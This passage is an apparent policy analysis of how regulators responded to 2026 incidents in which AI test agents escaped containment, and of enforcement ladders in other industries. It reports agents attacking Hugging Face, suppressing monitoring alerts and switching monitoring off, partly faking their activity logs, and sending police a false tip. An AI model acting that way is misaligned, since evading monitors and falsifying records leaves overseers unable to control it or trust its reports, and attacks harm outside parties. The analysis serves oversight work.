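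The office defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, since an office that receives hundreds of minor reports may miss an important one. The threshold is harder to defend when hundreds of agents attack another company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the law a critical first step but says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to amend the law to give developers clearer duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to apply cybersecurity measures throughout development.

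Earlier, in February, a watchdog group had filed a complaint with the state alleging that OpenAI violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

#### The lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early September. OpenAI already had a binding agreement with him, signed when it restructured in 2025, that contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October.

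On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading the public about how safely it ran its tests. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

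The most important remedy Bonta seeks in California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a court order to change how the company works. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the order would require monitoring and secure test environments. It would resemble a corrective action plan, except that a judge would impose it after litigation, rather than a regulator in the weeks after the incident. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

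He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. Lawmakers wrote the statute with misleading sales practices in mind rather than escaped software.

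OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches. But OpenAI's agents did more damage, and the company kept testing after seeing earlier escapes. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit may also affect how openly other developers talk to the state. OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of 80 incidents, which he uses as evidence against the company. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Wei and Heim found the same conflict between learning and deterrence in other industries. Bonta would answer that OpenAI disclosed too little and that he had to sue to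 learn more. Both points can be true. A law requiring every developer to report would reduce the disadvantage to companies that disclose.

### Federal inquiries and the White House accord

In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A letter from a senator is weaker than a subpoena because the company can decide how fully to reply. Also in September, Mission Local reported that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail".

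The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, went further by investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation became public on 30 September, and the FTC sent both companies subpoenas in mid-October. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas, citing an unnamed source who said the FTC also plans to seek testimony from senior executives.

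The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. This could work well against a developer that advertised strict containment and did not provide it, but it would work less well against one that had promised nothing, even if its tests were just as dangerous. Hugging Face was also a bystander to OpenAI's test rather than a consumer whom OpenAI had misled.

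The White House relied on the voluntary accord of 29 September, which addresses the same issues as the ladder's audit step. It also set up an AI task force whose members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. According to Engadget, the group seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

### The European Commission

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October after finding their voluntary statements insufficient. The Commission can make such a request informally or by a formal decision, and it has not said publicly which it used.

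KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The last question is close to a request for a repair plan.

The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that it plans to do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

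It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argue that the breaches may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument seems stronger because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, regardless of where the victim was. The exemption may also cover only part of the test, because the agents ran on two models and OpenAI had kept only one of them from the public.

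### The export controls of June

US export controls halted access to two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June, before any of these disclosures. This was the most forceful official measure of the year.

The government appears to have been reacting to what the models could do rather than to an incident, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet disclosed any of the breaches described above. Arnold and Llerena also cite the "regulatory response to Mythos", an Anthropic model, as an example of the federal government taking the lead when serious national security concerns emerge, but they do not connect it with an accident.

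Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign parties that should not have them. They can stop access quickly, which none of the inquiries after July did, but they are poorly suited to an unsafe test. An agent that escapes inside an American company's own network has not been exported to anyone. Halting access also does not, by itself, find the cause of a failure or fix it. The June measure shows that the federal government can act within days when it already has a legal power it can use, even one designed for another purpose.

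### Which steps were used, and by whom

The table lists these official measures alongside the companies' voluntary ones. A dash means that no response described here included that step.

| Step | Authorities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Subpoenas from California and the FTC; requests from the European Commission; a senator's letter | OpenAI's technical report; Anthropic's review of its test runs |
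| Warning | — | — |
| Corrective action | California has asked a court to order changes | OpenAI strengthened containment and monitoring |
| Outside audit | Voluntary commitments in the White House accord | OpenAI admitted METR and Redwood, within limits |
| Bond or insurance | — | — |
| Provisional authorisation | — | — |
| Suspension | Export controls in June, before the disclosures | OpenAI paused some frontier work; companies shelved releases |
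| Withdrawal | — | — |
| Penalty | California has asked for civil penalties | — |

Authorities acted mainly at the lowest step, and companies took most of the actions at the next few. The companies were also much faster. OpenAI announced its slower training and stronger containment four weeks after it disclosed the attack. The first reports of the European requests came after 12 weeks, and California sued after almost 17. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a developer controls its own servers and can act the same day. But the gap means that the developer decided how much to pause, for how long, and what evidence would justify resuming.

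Shortly before California's suit, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The courts were therefore choosing between ordering one company to test more safely and halting development at four. A regulator with a full range of graduated responses could have considered something in between, such as letting each company resume cyber tests once an outsider had checked its network.

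Incidents continued after the mild official response, but this does not necessarily mean the response failed, because a rise in disclosed incidents may partly reflect better detection. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget reports that in the same month Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. By then, companies were also searching harder for incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches because it went back through old tests.

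No developer that had a similar incident faced a stronger response, so nobody can tell whether an ordered audit or suspension would have prevented the later cases. The June export controls are not a useful comparison because they concerned a different company and probably a different problem.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes a stricter law would have helped. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right about coverage, but an annual audit might not have caught the weakness in time. That would have depended on when the auditor came and what OpenAI let them see. An audit in the spring might have missed the escapes that began to show in late May. If OpenAI had been required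 to commission an audit as soon as it saw them, the auditor would have had about six weeks before the attack.

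## How do other industries order their regulatory responses, and does it work?

No regulator has yet taken an AI developer through a full series of escalating responses, so the evidence on whether escalation works comes from other industries, such as nursing homes, nuclear power and banking. Much of the theory comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they wrote to settle a long dispute over whether companies obey only when punished or whether persuasion is enough.

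### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to do both, in a set order:

1. The regulator starts with persuasion. An inspector explains what is wrong and tries to agree a repair.
2. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator escalates. In their example it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the licence and finally revokes it.
3. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator comes back down.
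4. Throughout, the regulator keeps the severe measures available and makes sure companies know it will use them.

They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Valerie Braithwaite (2007) adds in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that the regulator should explain its disapproval, listen to objections and escalate when it sees no genuine effort to meet the standard. A regulator should therefore treat a developer that tries to fix its test network and fails differently from one that does not try.

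Regulators have practical reasons to start with persuasion. It takes fewer resources than punishment, and as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, a very punitive mine inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In the nursing homes that Braithwaite studied in Australia and the United States, staff gave inspectors a useful tip during nearly every inspection. But staff also talked because they feared being punished themselves, so the regulator could not rely on friendliness alone.

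A similar pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them. The next two levels are ordinary government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. California's law on frontier models is close to enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve developers' safety frameworks first.

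### Why tit-for-tat can beat leniency and punishment

The case for this order holds even if companies aren't well-meaning. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the developer's first.

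| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the regulator is always flexible, the developer evades every time and gets 5, while the regulator gets 0. If the regulator is always strict, the developer still evades, because it gets 1 by evading and 0 by complying, and the regulator also gets 1. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator starts flexible and then copies the developer's last move. If the developer always complies, both get 3 in every round.

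Whether the developer complies depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *δ* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A developer that evades once and then complies gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when the regulator punishes it, before returning to 3. Steady compliance would bring 3 + 3*δ* over those two rounds, which is more than 5 if *δ* exceeds two-thirds. Permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than the 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) from permanent evasion if *δ* exceeds one-half. A company that expects to deal with the regulator for years will probably meet both conditions, but one that is about to run out of money may not.

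Under simple tit-for-tat, a company can save money by delaying repairs and bargaining over them, even if it expects to comply in the end. The pyramid addresses this by making each delay bring more inspections and heavier penalties, so that waiting no longer saves money.

The model also depends on the regulator seeing each evasion. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask how useful such theories are to regulators that struggle to detect violations and cannot easily move staff to where they need them. Detection is a serious problem for AI, since authorities did not hear about most of OpenAI's lost agents until long afterwards.

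### Reactors: the Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a ladder with published triggers in 2000. Where they can calculate it, its staff grade a safety problem by how much it adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

- green: less than 1 in 1,000,000;
- white: between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000;
- yellow: between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000;
- red: more than 1 in 10,000.

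The indicators that plants report, such as unplanned shutdowns, also have colours. The Action Matrix maps the colours to five columns of response, simplified in the following table.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results | Routine inspections; the operator fixes problems itself |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Checks that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
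| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or several white ones in related areas | Looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | One red result, several yellow ones, or long-running problems | Sends a large team to examine the whole organisation, and obtains commitments to repair |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the plant is safe | Orders the plant to stay shut, and may suspend or revoke its licence |

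A single red result moves a plant straight to the fourth column of the matrix. NRC staff can depart from the matrix only with approval from the agency's top leadership. For the plant to move back to a lower column, its operator has to satisfy inspectors that it has dealt with the causes of the problem.

Arkansas Nuclear One shows how slow this can be. In March 2013, a generator part weighing more than 500 tons fell during a lift, killing one worker and injuring eight. The NRC took about 15 months to settle on a yellow grade. After another yellow grade, for poor flood protection, it moved the plant to the fourth column in March 2015. The plant returned to the first column in June 2018. That pace suits reactors, which change little from year to year, but a frontier developer may have replaced the model involved several times before the regulator grades the incident.

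The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the system in *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006). The NRC had made more than 4,000 findings since 2001. About 97 per cent were of low significance, and fewer than 1 per cent fell into the most serious grades. Of the 103 operating plants, 79 had received extra oversight at some point. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this pattern, with most of the activity at the lowest levels. The figures do not prove that graduated responses made plants safer, because every plant was under the same system, which left no comparison group.

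There is also evidence against the system. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC had rated the plant's performance as good until then, and its system could not respond to corrosion that nobody had reported. It later graded the problem red. A 2013 GAO review found that the number of minor findings per reactor differed by more than a factor of two between NRC regions, which suggests that inspectors' judgement matters a good deal at the lower grades.

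The NRC's great advantage is that engineers can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of core damage. Nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence the added risk of catastrophe from an escaped agent, so an AI regulator that borrowed the matrix would have to assign the colours largely by judgement.

### Banks: prompt corrective action

American banking supervisors follow a stricter sequence of responses. In the 1980s, they let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

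The table gives two of the ratios used to place a bank in a category. The risk-based ratio gives risky loans more weight than safe ones, while the leverage ratio weights all assets equally. If a bank's ratios point to different categories, the bank is placed in the worse one.

| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
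| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some types of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | New capital or a merger; limits on bonuses and on the interest it pays |
| Critically undercapitalised | Equity of 2% of assets or less | Same test | Closure or government control, normally within 90 days |

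Supervisors can add measures, and can treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, but they have little freedom to do less than the law requires. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee the bank's plan to restore capital, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets, which makes the plan work a bit like a bond.

*The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) used a statistical model to estimate changes in capital and risk together, and found that banks raised their capital ratios in response to FDICIA without taking offsetting credit risks. That is encouraging, though the economy was also recovering during those years, which made it easier for banks to rebuild capital.

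Prompt corrective action did much worse in a crisis. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) examined banks before and during the financial crisis. Supervisors' use of the procedure rose about tenfold. The law's main purpose was to avoid losses to the deposit insurance fund, but every bank that went through the procedure for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through it.

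The triggers fired too late because a bank reports a loss of capital only after its loans have gone bad. GAO found that supervisors had often seen trouble well before a bank failed but had not acted on it consistently. It recommended considering other triggers that would force earlier action. Jones and King had warned of the problem in *The Implementation of Prompt Corrective Action* (1995), where they applied the new thresholds to data from 1984 to 1989 and found that most troubled banks would not have counted as undercapitalised. The problem persists, since Silicon Valley Bank was still well capitalised on paper when it failed in March 2023.

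So the law required supervisors to act once the ratios had fallen, but let them wait until then. An AI law that allows strong measures only after a death or a large loss would have the same fault.

### What studies of other ladders found

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), a blog post on applications of the theory, cautions that not every escalation system is responsive regulation as Ayres and Braithwaite meant it. The two ladders above don't fit that meaning, because they respond mainly to a measured condition, a plant's risk or a bank's capital, and much less to whether the company is cooperating. Their failures are therefore evidence more about triggers than about tit-for-tat.

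Air pollution offers a closer test. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders much more than first-time ones and gives them a special status that brings closer scrutiny. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, fitted a model of how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls to plants' actual behaviour. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total in fines. Keeping damage at its existing level without escalation would require the agency to raise fines by 519 per cent. These figures come from a model rather than an experiment, but they are the best evidence that escalation itself has an effect beyond the size of the penalties.

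How inspectors behave seems to matter too. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) compared Australian nursing homes' compliance at two inspections. Compliance improved where inspectors had disapproved firmly but treated managers with respect. It fell by about as much where they had treated managers as bad people, and by less where they had simply been tolerant. Inspectors did not choose their style at random, so differences between the homes may explain some of the result.

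Most experiments test only a single step. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared California workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not picked. The picked workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The inspectors could impose fines, so the study tested a low step backed by higher ones.

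John Braithwaite cites *What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. The review pooled dozens of studies of corporate crime and found that combinations of measures deterred it more reliably than single measures. However, combining measures does not necessarily mean escalating from one to the next, and the review barely addresses the order in which a regulator should use them.

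Overall, these studies give moderate support to escalation in industries with thousands of similar sites and frequent inspections. Frontier AI has few developers and few incidents, so a regulator will have far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

### A simulated AI regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* is the closest thing to a test with AI developers, but the developers are simulated. Its simulated market runs for 40 months and includes six developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a news outlet and a regulator. In one version, language models play the developers, the funders and the regulator. In another, fixed rules determine what they do.

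The regulator sees benchmark scores, market shares, news and the number of recent incidents at each developer, but not how capable or safe the models really are. In the rule-based version, the thresholds for low, medium and high responses are incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. After using a measure, the regulator must wait before using it again. The wait ranges from 3 months for voluntary pledges to 10 months for a financial penalty, with no wait for an emergency investigation. When a language model plays the regulator, it can choose any measure but must wait 3 months after each intervention.

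In one run, for example, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month because of a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, after customers had already imposed most of the penalty.

The simulation did not show whether the regulator helped. When the researchers removed it, the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction between runs, so they drew no conclusion. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence, for several reasons:

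- The researchers assumed that a sanction cuts a developer's chance of an incident by a quarter while it lasts. A fall in incidents would partly repeat that assumption.
- The language models playing developers receive no notice of the regulator's actions and can only notice the effects, such as a smaller budget. Tit-for-tat needs the company to know what it is being punished for.
- In the rule-based version, developers do move money into safety after an intervention, but only because the researchers wrote a rule that makes them.
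- The study's main subject was whether AI benchmarks should keep their questions secret, and the regulator was part of the background.

The researchers describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It could be more useful if they told the developers about each sanction and compared a regulator that escalates with one that always fines.

### Objections to the pyramid

#### Some harms leave no second chance

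Tit-for-tat lets a company evade the rules once before the regulator responds. This is tolerable if the result is a dirty kitchen in a nursing home, but not if a model has helped someone make a biological weapon. Even a small chance of such harm can outweigh the benefits of a good relationship with the developer.

A regulator can choose its starting point according to the possible harm and still move step by step afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the right strategy depends on context, and that different industries need different sanctions. The NRC, for example, moves a reactor directly to the fourth column after one red result. For an AI developer, the regulator might begin with persuasion over a late report, but with a suspension if a model had copied itself to outside servers. Vehicle permits and rocket launches, which a later section covers, also depend on strong controls at the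 start. This approach works only if the regulator can recognise a potentially irreversible danger early, which is harder for AI than for reactors.

#### A few powerful companies can capture the regulator

A regulator that deals with the same companies for years may start to see things their way. The risk is greater in frontier AI because there are few developers, they are rich, and they know far more about their models than officials do. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that frontier AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and recommends urgently building up their capacity. A developer gains more by influencing the regulator's judgement when the ladder of responses relies more on it.

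Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to include public interest groups as a third party in the negotiations, and to let rival groups compete for that place so that it does not go to a compliant one. In AI, this might mean that an independent safety organisation sees the incident logs and comments on the repair plan. This would require strict confidentiality rules, since the logs could reveal trade secrets or ways to attack other systems. For poor countries that struggle to confront powerful corporations, Braithwaite later proposed "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator escalates by drawing in other organisations. The separate inquiries by California, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission in 2026 were a rough version of this, but they had no agreed order.

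Fixed triggers are another defence, because they leave officials less room to make concessions, but they are rigid. *From Principles to Rules* notes that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated. A capability threshold written for this year's models, for example, may be useless for next year's.

#### Punishment can cause resentment

Companies that think a penalty is unfair may cooperate less afterwards. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that the success of tit-for-tat depends on how well the regulator can keep the law in line with people's sense of right and wrong. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out for an industry-wide problem shows how such resentment can arise. A published ladder of responses that treats similar incidents alike would make that complaint harder to sustain.

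#### Nobody believes in a top step that costs too much

A regulator whose only strong power is to close a company down may never use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, a measure so drastic that officials can impose it only for extraordinary offences. Stations know this, so the threat does little to deter them.

A mild penalty can deter a developer more than a severe one if the developer thinks it much more likely to be imposed. Suppose a full suspension would cost a developer $2 billion, but the developer puts the chance of it at 1 in 200. The expected cost is $10 million. A two-week halt to cyber tests might cost $50 million, but if the developer thinks it 60 per cent likely, the expected cost is $30 million, three times that of the suspension.

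This happened at Davis-Besse. In late 2001, before anyone had found the hole, NRC staff suspected cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead let it run until February. Its inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding intermediate steps so that the regulator always has a response it can realistically use. They also want the top of the pyramid to be as severe as possible, because a company that refuses every milder measure must face a penalty it cannot withstand. These aims are compatible if the severe measure can be narrow, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can be. A narrow order harms the public much less than a full shutdown, so a developer has more reason to expect the regulator to use it.

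## What should move a developer up or down the ladder?

Nuclear regulators built their triggers on estimates of core damage, and banking regulators built theirs on capital ratios. An AI regulator has no comparable measure, so it has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

| Factor | Evidence a regulator needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Losses, injuries, repair bills | Victims, hospitals, insurers |
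| Potential harm | Tests of what the model can do; the access it had | Developer, outside evaluators |
| Loss of control | Complete agent logs; when staff noticed and stopped it | Developer, cloud provider |
| Fault | Test plans, earlier alerts, internal messages | Developer and its staff |
| Recurrence | Past incidents and the number of tests run | Developer, other regulators |
| Candour | The developer's report, compared with logs and victims' records | Developer, victims |
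| Speed of repair | Dated changes and a repeat of the failed test | Developer, auditor |

A regulator should choose the starting rung based on potential harm, loss of control and recurrence, because these indicate how dangerous the next few months may be. It should then decide how soon to move the developer down based on the developer's candour and speed of repair. Fault matters most for fines, and a regulator will seldom know much about it in the first week. Actual harm determines what victims are owed, but it is a poor guide to future danger.

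Two of the factors, recurrence and honesty, are easy to misread. A developer that searches its old tests for incidents, as Anthropic did, will have more on record than one that never looks, so a regulator that counts recurrence carelessly will penalize developers for searching. A developer can also file a false report in good faith. METR found that OpenAI's agents had partly faked their own activity logs, and staff who relied on such logs could mislead a regulator without knowing it.

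### Triggers that wait for harm

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to write triggers that someone could apply under time pressure. Their question was when an incident needs an international response, which is narrower than what a regulator should do to a developer, but the difficulties are much the same. They settled on eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

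1. Did an AI system contribute to the event?
2. Is the event in scope? (Military uses, for example, may not be.)
3. Is it one of a few events that call for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events?
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Is the harm irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed weak controls elsewhere?

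The possible responses are to escalate, send an alert or take no action. The intent of the people involved was considered as a further criterion but dropped, because an assessor can rarely establish it early on.

They then tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variants with a detail changed, such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The criteria worked well for events with a clear start and an identifiable cause, such as a state-backed group's use of Anthropic's coding agent for espionage.

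The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the European and Californian definitions, most of which require harm to have happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer can see a thief copy its model's weights but not what the thief does with them. The developer therefore cannot tell whether the theft has crossed the threshold. A hospital may see the victims of an attack without knowing that a stolen model played any part, so it would not know there is anything to report.

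Some European wording is hard to apply even with full information. For example, an infringement of duties "intended to protect fundamental rights" counts as a serious incident, but a developer would have to list those duties, decide what infringes each one and work out how to detect an infringement in its own data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. One might be the number of people whose private records an agent opened.

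For the gravest risks, they argue for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, if three conditions hold together:

- there is little time in which to intervene;
- without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely;
- nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences.

Their examples are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a frontier model's weights when nobody has confirmed containment, and an AI system that evades its developer's control.

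The invented agent arguably belongs in the last group while it is loose over the weekend. The developer has the logs and the software company has the broken booking system, so neither can see the whole incident. By Monday the staff have stopped the test, so the case for an emergency measure depends on whether the agent left anything running elsewhere. A regulator could reasonably halt similar tests for the few days it takes to find out.

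Near misses need their own rule. In January 2026, security researchers broke into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, because the researchers disclosed the hole and the exposure ended within hours. A criminal could have done far more harm with the same access. Under the near-miss criterion, an incident leads to an alert if the averted harm would have been severe and the same weakness could exist in other systems. A national regulator should not require the second condition, since a weakness found at only one developer is still a reason to act against that developer.

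*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would drop harm from the definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a safety case limited to threats to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could investigate and then require every relevant developer, not only the one that reported, to improve its safeguards.

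An advantage of this trigger is that the open connection would have been reportable before any agent used it, if the developer had claimed that test agents could not reach the internet. But the developer writes the case, and a vague case contains few claims that an event could weaken, so the regulator would have to reject vague ones. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would not apply to a test of an unreleased model unless it were extended. Ortega says that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well.

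### Harms that build up without one event

Some harms build up from incidents that nobody would report individually. In early 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rank as a modest harm, but the total harm was enormous, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. Gomez and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how their criteria caught this case. In one passage, they credit the severity test, applied to the images as a group. In another, they say that the harm never reached the "severe" level in any single category, and that only its spread across borders led to escalation. Their scale also gave no extra weight to images of children.

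Their remedy is to group small incidents that occur within a set period and share a cause. The incidents may be linked by technology (the same model or dataset), capability (several models behaving alike) or context (the same kind of use or group of victims). OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control would be obvious candidates for grouping. If thirty of them happened through the same type of network fault, that would justify an audit even if each was trivial.

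Grouping works less well for continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These figures do not establish that the chatbot caused the symptoms. But if it contributes to even some of them, a trigger based on the existence of harm would always be active, and regulators would soon learn nothing from it. If the trigger ignored this harm, they would miss any deterioration.

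Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from finance, where banks always lose some money to fraud and supervisors react when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" measure different things. Next, they would have to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Only then could a regulator set tolerances. Under these, a steady rate of 7 users in 10,000 might not trigger a new measure, but a jump to 10 within a month would.

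A regulator that limits only increases in a developer's rate of harm risks accepting whatever harm already exists, which would allow a developer with a bad record to cause more harm than others. The regulator could reduce this risk by also capping the rate itself, at the same level for every developer.

### A public-health alternative

Epidemiologists have long had to act on case counts that they know to be incomplete. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt their approach by placing each kind of incident in one of six phases:

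| Phase | Suggested or likely response |
|---|---|
| No evidence that it occurs | Watch for early signs |
| Rare | Watch for early signs |
| Expanding rapidly, without effective controls | Investigate at once |
| Endemic (steady and common), without effective controls | Investigate at once; tighten supervision |
| Endemic, with controls | Keep monitoring and enforcing |
| Rare, with controls | Keep monitoring |

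A kind of incident can also move backwards, for example when a control stops working.

Researchers tested whether a computer could assign the phases using data on self-driving cars, because companies must report collisions to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They classified each month twice, once from media reports in the AI Incident Database and once from the official records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator that relied on press coverage to trigger its measures would therefore have done little better than guessing.

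The number of incidents also has to be weighed against how much the system was used. The number of self-driving incidents reported in the media stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles, so the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. For agents, the rate can be measured per test run. Anthropic's three breaches amount to about one in 47,000 runs. To compare that with OpenAI's record, a regulator would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and whether both companies counted the same things.

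Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase with the help of statistics, rather than a count setting it automatically. Their evidence against the automatic method is much stronger than their evidence for relying on experts. They identified three turning points in the industry's history by reasoning through the media reports themselves, without convening a panel. They had already analysed the official data, so the test was not blind.

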